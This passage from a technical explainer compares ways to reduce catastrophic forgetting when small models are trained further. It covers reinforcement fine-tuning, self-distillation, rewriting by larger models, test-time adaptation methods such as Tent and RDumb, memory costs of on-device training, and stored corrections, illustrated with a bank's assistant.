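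Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and pushes the model away from wrong ones. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it retained about as much as GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other models forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's balance of learning and forgetting, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

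When the researchers repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general abilities, but all three could reach high accuracy on chemistry only by losing much of what they could do before.

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage over a longer sequence of tasks. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images, on seven tasks in turn. The table shows the model's scores after the last task.

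| Measure | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 49.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Average drop from each task's best score | – | 10.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Medical images (one of the seven) | 21.8% | 62.2% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.5% | 30.6% | 48.3% |

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and three tasks, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 4.4 points, and GRPO lowered them by 0.4. Replaying old examples at a ratio of 25% reduced the drop from supervised fine-tuning only to 2.8 points.

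The comparison probably exaggerates GRPO's advantage, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high. GRPO also learned much less about the medical images. *RL's Razor* provides better evidence, because it tested several learning rates for each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well.

Lai and colleagues explain the result differently from Shenfeld and colleagues. If all the sampled answers to a question receive the same score, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, and the question does not change the model. GRPO therefore skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains on all of them. Training only on the model's correct answers also skips questions it always gets wrong, so the test in *RL's Razor* does not rule out that part of the explanation.

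*Retaining by Doing* supports the view that the model's own answers are the main reason for the difference, with results from several tasks, model sizes and model families. It also suggests having the model generate new answers only at the start of each pass through the data, to save compute.

But reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* found on a newer sequence of reasoning tasks with images. This contradicts the claim by Lai and colleagues that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting, though the paper did not repeat their experiment. Its explanation is that the usual KL penalty limits changes only on the current task. Training on the model's own answers has the same weakness.

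Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. The bank may have examples of good summaries but no program that can score new ones. If a small model answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of including a correct one.

### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation fine-tuning uses worked answers instead of scores. In this method, which Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe, one model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the question. As the teacher, it also sees a worked answer in its prompt, with an instruction to respond in its own way. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's:

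L(θ) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π(y|x, c)]

Here x is the question, c is the worked answer, π_θ is the student and π is the teacher. The average is over answers y that the student writes. The loss is high when the student writes answers that would be much less probable if it were also given the worked answer.

For example, suppose the student is writing a request to a software tool and has reached the tool's name. Without the worked answer, the model gives the wrong tool a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With the worked answer, it gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at this token is about 1.15, so training changes the prediction substantially. At many other tokens, the worked answer makes little difference to the probabilities, so training hardly changes the model.

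Shenfeld and colleagues got better results when they reversed the order of the two distributions in the divergence. At each step, they also moved the teacher's weights 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it did not benefit from what the student had learned, and using the student's current weights for the teacher made training unstable.

The method needs a teacher that is correct and close to the original model. Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of the tool-use problems without a worked answer and all of them with one. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the worked answers in the usual way. The table shows accuracy on each new task, then the average on six older tests.

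| New task | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% / 65.5% | 66.2% / 53.4% | 70.2% / 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% / 65.5% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 70.6% / 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% / 65.5% | 35.5% / 60.2% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

Self-distillation can also keep a model reasoning before it answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that contained no written reasoning. Plain fine-tuning shortened its responses from an average of 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The models that Paula and colleagues trained on bare arithmetic answers may also have got worse because they reasoned less before answering.

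Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to generate an answer to every question. The student also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which make no sense when the prompt includes no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely prevented this.

Later work questions whether the student should fully imitate the teacher. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the teacher as a mixture of old and new behaviour, with the worked answer determining the weight of each. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that full imitation favours learning the new task over keeping old abilities, and proposes limiting the teacher's influence.

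### Why self-distillation fails in small models

A teacher is useful only if it can understand a worked answer and apply it in its own words, and small models are worse at this. On chemistry, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation beat plain fine-tuning by 7 points with 14 billion parameters and by 4 points with 7 billion. With 3 billion, it did worse than plain fine-tuning. Koh and colleagues extended the comparison to smaller Qwen2.5 models. Retention here is the average score on 14 tests of older abilities.

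| Parameters | Chemistry: plain / self-distillation | Retention: plain / self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 56.8% / 38.5% | 28.2% / 30.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 64.9% / 53.6% | 44.1% / 41.8% |
| 3 billion | 68.8% / 65.9% | 52.6% / 51.5% |

With self-distillation, the smallest model kept more of its older abilities but learned far less chemistry. The two larger models did worse on both measures.

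Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite worked answers for tool use, to examine the training data such models produce as teachers. On average, only about 60% of the rewritten answers were correct, and 8.2% no longer contained the reasoning. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem.

Some of the gap may come from the training settings. Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate for plain fine-tuning and used it for every method. They also describe a frozen teacher, which worked less well in the earlier study. But self-distillation still fell behind in that study's 3-billion-parameter model, even with several learning rates tried and a teacher that was updated along with the student.

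### Rewriting by a slightly larger model

Koh and colleagues' remedy is to have a somewhat larger model from the same family rewrite the answers. Models in one family tend to write alike, so the small model should find the rewritten answers fairly probable. The method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the rewriting model. Its answers must be more probable under the small model than the original answers are, and more often correct than the small model's own rewrites. Among the models that qualify, the developer picks the one whose answers the small model finds most probable. For Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, Koh and colleagues used the versions with 7 and 14 billion.
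2. The larger model receives each question with its worked answer and rewrites the answer in its own words, keeping the conclusion and format.
3. A program compares the conclusion with the original one and discards the rewrite if they differ. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this removed about 1% of the chemistry answers and 16% of the tool-use answers.
4. The small model trains on the remaining answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

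For a question about the half-life of carbon-14, the original answer called the figure a well-established fact used in radiocarbon dating, gave the value, and then named the matching option. The rewrite gave only the value and the option, in one sentence. It therefore left the small model less unfamiliar text to learn, but it also dropped the remark about radiocarbon dating.

Koh and colleagues tested the method on chemistry, tool use, medicine and a mixture of four sciences. The table gives averages over these four tasks and the three small models. Acquisition is accuracy on the new task. In ordinary distillation, the larger model answers the questions without seeing the worked answers, and the program again discards wrong answers. The scores for ordinary distillation and the retention score for self-distillation are calculated from the published results.

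| Method | Acquisition | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.2% | 42.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.2% | 40.5% |
| Self-distillation | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Anchored fine-tuning, which limits how far outputs drift | 46.1% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary distillation, 7-billion-parameter model | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Rewriting, 7-billion-parameter model | 56.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewriting, 14-billion-parameter model | 56.4% | 41.8% |

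The small models learned the new task best with rewriting, and they forgot roughly half as much as with plain fine-tuning. But they retained no more of their old abilities than with anchored fine-tuning, and about 1 point less than with ordinary distillation, which caused no forgetting on average. A developer who cares most about old abilities might therefore prefer ordinary distillation, even though it led to scores 8.5 points lower than rewriting on the new task.

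More than half of rewriting's advantage over plain fine-tuning in acquisition comes from medicine. Plain fine-tuning on medical questions lowered the models' average accuracy on them from 42.3% to 35.4%, while rewriting raised it to 45.9%. Ordinary distillation did just as well in medicine and retained 2.2 points more, probably because the larger model already knew the answers. On the other three tasks, rewriting beat plain fine-tuning by 1 to 3 points. Koh and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

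Training on a model's own outputs doesn't always prevent forgetting. In another comparison, the small models wrote their own answers and learned from a larger teacher model's predictions at each token. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, acquisition averaged 39.5% and retention 40.3%, both below plain fine-tuning. A small model's answers may be so poor that even a good teacher's next-token predictions are of little use.

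It is less clear how closely the rewriting model has to match the small one. Koh and colleagues also tried two stronger models from outside the Qwen2.5 family, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. On chemistry, the small models reached 66.8% with rewrites from Qwen2.5 7B and 60.8% with Gemma's, although 99.8% of Gemma's rewrites were correct. This fits the idea that familiar wording matters more than the rewriting model's ability. But the small models assigned the lowest probability to Qwen3.5's rewrites and still reached 65.1% with them, slightly more than with Qwen2.5 14B's. On tool use, Gemma's rewrites worked about as well as those from Qwen2.5 7B.

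The bank would need the larger model only to prepare the training data, so it could run that model on a server and install only the small one on its analysts' laptops. The method suits tasks such as classifying central-bank statements, where a program can check whether the rewritten answer has the same label as the original. For summaries, the bank would need another way to find rewrites that change the meaning.

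## Adapting on the device with little memory and no labels

The methods described so far need labelled examples and usually a server to train the model. A camera or phone that receives unfamiliar inputs often has neither. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, using only unlabelled inputs. It can quickly recover much of the accuracy that an image classifier loses to noise or bad weather, but it can also ruin the classifier if it runs for too long.

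### Training a model to be confident

A classifier's confident predictions are right more often than its uncertain ones. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, therefore update the network so that its predictions become more confident. Their method, also called Tent, measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one answer has a probability of 1, and highest when all answers are equally probable.

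Tent changes only the normalization layers, which bring each feature to a standard scale:

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, which normally stay fixed after training. Tent recalculates them for every batch of new inputs, so a change that affects all the images alike, such as dim light, partly cancels out. It then adjusts γ and β by gradient descent to reduce the average entropy of the network's predictions on the batch. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and their new values apply from the next batch.

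Suppose a network gives a foggy photograph a probability of 0.5 for "car", 0.3 for "truck" and 0.2 for "bus". The entropy H is 1.03. The gradient of the entropy with respect to each answer's score is −p(log p + H), where p is that answer's probability. A gradient descent step of size 1 on the scores therefore raises "car" by 0.17 and lowers "truck" by 0.05 and "bus" by 0.12. The probabilities become 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17, and the entropy falls to 0.98.

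This calculation does not use the correct answer, so if the photograph shows a truck, the step is the same and makes the error worse. Repeating it would bring the entropy to zero with the network certain of "car". Tent averages the entropy over a batch to make this harder, because all the images share the same γ and β. But the average is also zero if the network gives every image the same answer with complete certainty.

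Tent works well over short periods. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, it averaged 44.0% error, against 49.9% for recalculating μ and σ alone. The recalculation can account for much of the benefit. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that under the strongest pixel noise, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 2.2% without adaptation, 15.5% with recalculated statistics and 28.4% with Tent.

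Tent can also fail from the start. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, which is easier, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

### How errors build up

Each update changes the predictions that the next update depends on. If fog makes a network predict "car" slightly too often, Tent strengthens that bias. The network then misclassifies more trucks and buses as cars, and updates on later batches strengthen the bias further. Eventually the network may predict only a few of its possible classes.

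Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, measured the decline on small photographs in 100 categories, with 15 types of corruption presented one after another. Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, compared with 41.2% on the last for the same network without adaptation.

The same adaptation process can first improve a model and later destroy it. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a two-class problem in which one direction in the data separates the classes and the shift adds noise in another. Strong noise spreads the inputs so widely that most lie far from any boundary drawn across the noisy direction, so a classifier that relies on the noise is confident but inaccurate. Adaptation settled on the useful direction when the noise was moderate, but when the noise was strong it passed through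 that direction, where accuracy was high, and continued towards the noise.

The adapted weights kept growing in this small model, and Press and colleagues saw the same growth in a ResNet-50. But the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, so a developer can't use it as an early warning.

### Filters, averaged teachers and resets

Niu and colleagues' method, EATA, does not learn from inputs whose predictions have entropy above 0.4 log C, where C is the number of classes, or closely resemble the running average of earlier predictions. With three classes the limit is 0.44, so EATA would skip the foggy photograph. It would still learn from a wrong answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.95. EATA also penalises changes to weights that matter for ordinary images, as elastic weight consolidation does. Under strong noise, the filters saved computation by cutting the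 number of images that needed a gradient from 50,000 to about 19,000, and they lowered the error from 71.6% to 65.0%.

CoTTA, the method of Wang, Fink and colleagues, trains the network (the student) to match the predictions of a second copy (the teacher). The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so one bad batch changes them little. When the original network is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over many altered copies of the image. After every step, CoTTA also resets each of the student's weights to its value before adaptation with a small probability, 1% in the original experiments. At that rate, it resets about 63% of the weights at least once in 100 steps. On the 100-category test, CoTTA's average error was 32.5%, compared with 60.9% for Tent.

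The extra network and the altered copies make CoTTA resource-intensive for a small device. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) classifies such teacher–student designs as memory-intensive. *CTTA-T* (2025) adapts the idea to text, but restores weights in the teacher instead, to avoid disturbing the model during use.

Press and colleagues tried a much simpler remedy called RDumb. It uses EATA's filters without the penalty and resets the whole network to its original weights every 1,000 steps. They tested it on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one corruption gradually replaced another. The table shows a ResNet-50's average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

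| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without the penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent and CoTTA both ended up worse than no adaptation. Recalculating the statistics was safer because it starts over with each batch, so errors don't accumulate. A shorter test would have been misleading, because on 750,000 images EATA did slightly better without its penalty than with it.

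The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CoTTA and EATA. Press and colleagues describe CoTTA as restoring 0.1% of the weights per step, a tenth of the original rate. They also calculated EATA's penalty from the first images of the corrupted stream, whereas Niu and colleagues meant it to be calculated from images like the training data.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. Press and colleagues found that the network needed about 200 steps to regain its best accuracy, and that intervals between 500 and 2,000 steps worked almost equally well.

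Adapting for 1,000 steps at 64 images per step requires 64,000 images. A traffic camera that classifies one image per second would collect that many in 18 hours, but someone who takes 20 photographs a day would need almost nine years. For the photographer, recalculated statistics might provide most of the benefit that adaptation can give.

### Small networks and small batches

There is little sign that small networks collapse sooner than large ones. On the medium stream, EATA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 12.2% to 26.8% and that of a ResNet-50 from 17.3% to 35.4%. RDumb's resets beat EATA by 5.7 points on the smaller network and 3.5 on the larger. That could mean the smaller one drifted more, but the difference between these gains is slight. A much larger vision transformer did collapse under EATA, with its accuracy falling from 42.0% to 38.5%. Strengthening the penalty made the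 collapse worse, while RDumb raised the transformer's accuracy to 50.2%. The transformer also has a different design, so its size may not be why it collapsed.

Resets do not guarantee an improvement either. Another transformer scored 9.3% on the hard stream without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb.

Small batches are a clearer danger, and a device often receives one input at a time. When Niu and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 strongly noisy images one at a time, accuracy was 0.1% with both Tent and EATA without its penalty. This was no better than guessing and worse than the 2.2% the network reached without adaptation. One image gives a poor estimate of μ and σ, and adaptation can easily make a single prediction more confident without making it correct. Keeping the previous 31 images and adapting to all 32 together raised accuracy to 28.1% for Tent and 30.8% for EATA without its penalty.

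Adaptation can also reduce accuracy when the inputs contain a mix of corruptions. On a shuffled mixture of all 15 corruptions at full strength, Tent lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%, while EATA raised it to 26.6%.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers with batch normalization. Language models normally calculate μ and σ separately for each token, so they have no batch statistics to update. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested Tent on a transformer of this kind that labels the parts of street scenes. Over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, its score in fog fell from 69.0 to 61.8 with Tent but stayed at about 71 with CoTTA, compared with 69.1 without adaptation. The bank would therefore have little reason to expect Tent to help its assistant with this year's news, especially since making the assistant more confident could not teach it new facts.

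### Why training takes more memory than use

If labels are available, the device can train the model in the ordinary way, but memory becomes the main obstacle. During inference, the device can discard most of a layer's results, called activations, once the next layer has used them. Training uses many of them again to compute gradients. For a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient for W is the gradient for y multiplied by x, so the device has to keep x until the gradient has travelled back to that layer.

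Freezing most of the weights does not remove this memory use. The weights of a ResNet-50 take up about 100 megabytes at 32 bits each, and Tent trains less than 1% of them. Yet Niu and colleagues report that Tent used 5,675 megabytes with batches of 64 images.

The earlier memory estimates for a language model with 1 billion parameters (16 gigabytes for full fine-tuning and about 2.2 for LoRA) left out activations. If the model has 16 layers, trains on two 512-token texts at once, and stores about 40,000 numbers per token in each layer at 2 bytes each, the activations take 1,024 × 16 × 40,000 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 gigabytes. Storing a 4-byte score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, at every position in the texts, adds 0.5 gigabytes.

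| Memory needed | Use only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam's averages | 2.0 GB | 2.2 GB | 16.0 GB |
| Activations and scores | under 0.1 GB | 1.8 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Total | about 2 GB | 4.0 GB | 17.8 GB |

LoRA saves little memory in the second row because the gradient must still pass back through the layers. The estimate leaves out software overhead, but it is consistent with the experiment by Paula and colleagues, who used the same batch size and a maximum of 512 tokens. They trained models of about this size with LoRA on an 11-gigabyte graphics card, where full fine-tuning would not have fitted.

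*On-device Training* (2022) describes several ways to reduce these needs. The computer can process a batch in smaller pieces, move data to slower storage, or discard activations and recalculate them when computing the gradient. In the example, keeping only each layer's input and recalculating the rest would shrink the activations from 1.3 gigabytes to about 0.15, but would require roughly a third more computation. With the frozen weights also stored at 4 bits, LoRA would need about 1.3 gigabytes in total, which a recent phone could provide.

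### Training in 256 kilobytes

Microcontrollers, the tiny computers in sensors and household appliances, have thousands of times less memory than a phone. In *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on a microcontroller. Ordinary software needed 303 megabytes to train a network with only 250,000 parameters on one image at a time. The researchers reduced this to 141 kilobytes.

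Lin and colleagues reduced memory use partly by training only some of the weights. Many layers compute y = Wx + b, and the gradient for the bias b does not depend on x. Updating only the biases therefore requires no stored inputs, but the model learns less. Lin and colleagues measured how much training each layer's weights improved accuracy, then searched for the combination that improved it most within the memory limit. This cut memory use by a factor of 7 to 9. They also applied each update as soon as its gradient was ready and then discarded the gradient, which cut memory use by another factor of 2.4 to 3.2.

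The network also had to train with 8-bit weights, which distorted the size of the updates relative to the weights. Suppose a layer stores each weight divided by a scale s of 0.01. The stored weights are 100 times as large as the real ones and their gradients are 100 times as small, so each update is 10,000 times too small relative to the stored weight. Multiplying the gradients by 1/s² corrects this.

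On a standard task, recognising whether a picture contains a person, the network matched the accuracy of one trained on a server. The experiments measured how well networks learned new tasks but did not measure forgetting. According to *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024), methods that save memory by storing no activations can have poor accuracy when the shift is large.

A device can combine partial training with replay. As long as the early layers stay frozen, their outputs for an old image don't change, so the device can store those outputs and feed them straight into the later layers without running the early layers again. This may also save storage. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 128 pixels takes up 49 kilobytes, while the output of a late layer with 100 features at each of 16 positions takes up only 1.6 kilobytes at 8 bits per value.

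For language models, by contrast, the bank should store the text, because it takes up less memory than a layer's output. A text of 250 tokens takes up about 1 kilobyte, while one layer's output for it, with 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, takes up 1 megabyte.

### Memory outside the weights

A developer can also leave the weights alone and store new information separately. A common method is to find relevant examples or summaries and add them to the prompt, but small models are worse than large ones at working out how these apply to the question.

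In *MIITA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 15 language tasks learned in turn, limiting each method's storage to 1% of the size of the training data. With Qwen3 4B, two methods that put summaries in the prompt averaged 38.4 and 40.1 after the last task, better than the 34.2 from fine-tuning a single LoRA adapter. With the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, they averaged 26.5 and 28.6, worse than LoRA's 31.2.

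Their own method, MIITA, stores corrections instead of text. Let h be the model's last internal state before it scores the possible next tokens, W the matrix that turns h into scores, and p the resulting probabilities. If y is the correct token, the direction in which h should move to make y more probable is

d = Wᵀ(e_y − p)

where e_y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. MIITA scales this direction to length 1 and merges it with similar ones already in memory.

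Suppose the bank's assistant has to choose between "higher" and "lower" for a central-bank statement, and their scores are the two numbers in h = (1, 1.4). It gives "higher", the correct answer, a probability of 0.40. The stored direction is (0.71, −0.71). When a similar statement arrives later, MIITA adds half of this direction to h, which becomes (1.35, 1.05), and the probability of "higher" rises to 0.58. The correction applies only to that answer, and the weights never change.

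MIITA chooses corrections by looking for stored examples with a similar meaning and for directions that would make the current prediction more confident. Relying on confidence has the same weakness as in Tent, since a wrong correction can also increase it. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the average score was 34.7 with confidence alone, 36.2 with meaning alone and 40.6 with both. Choosing corrections using the right answers gave 47.3, so better retrieval could still improve the method considerably.

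MIITA had the best final scores and the least forgetting on all four of the study's benchmarks, for both model sizes. But it did not eliminate forgetting, even though the weights were frozen. On the 15 tasks, the smaller model's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.9 for LoRA. As the memory grows, the right correction becomes harder to find, and merging or deleting entries to save space can remove useful ones.

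The method also needs labelled examples, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot add abilities the original model lacks. A correction can switch the assistant from "lower" to "higher" if the assistant already represents the difference between the two kinds of statement, but it cannot teach a model arithmetic.

MIITA's advantage also depends on the tight storage limit. When Li and colleagues removed the limit for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a method that replayed old examples during training did best. A sensor may have room for only 1%. The bank's laptops can easily hold the old examples, so replay is probably the better choice for them.
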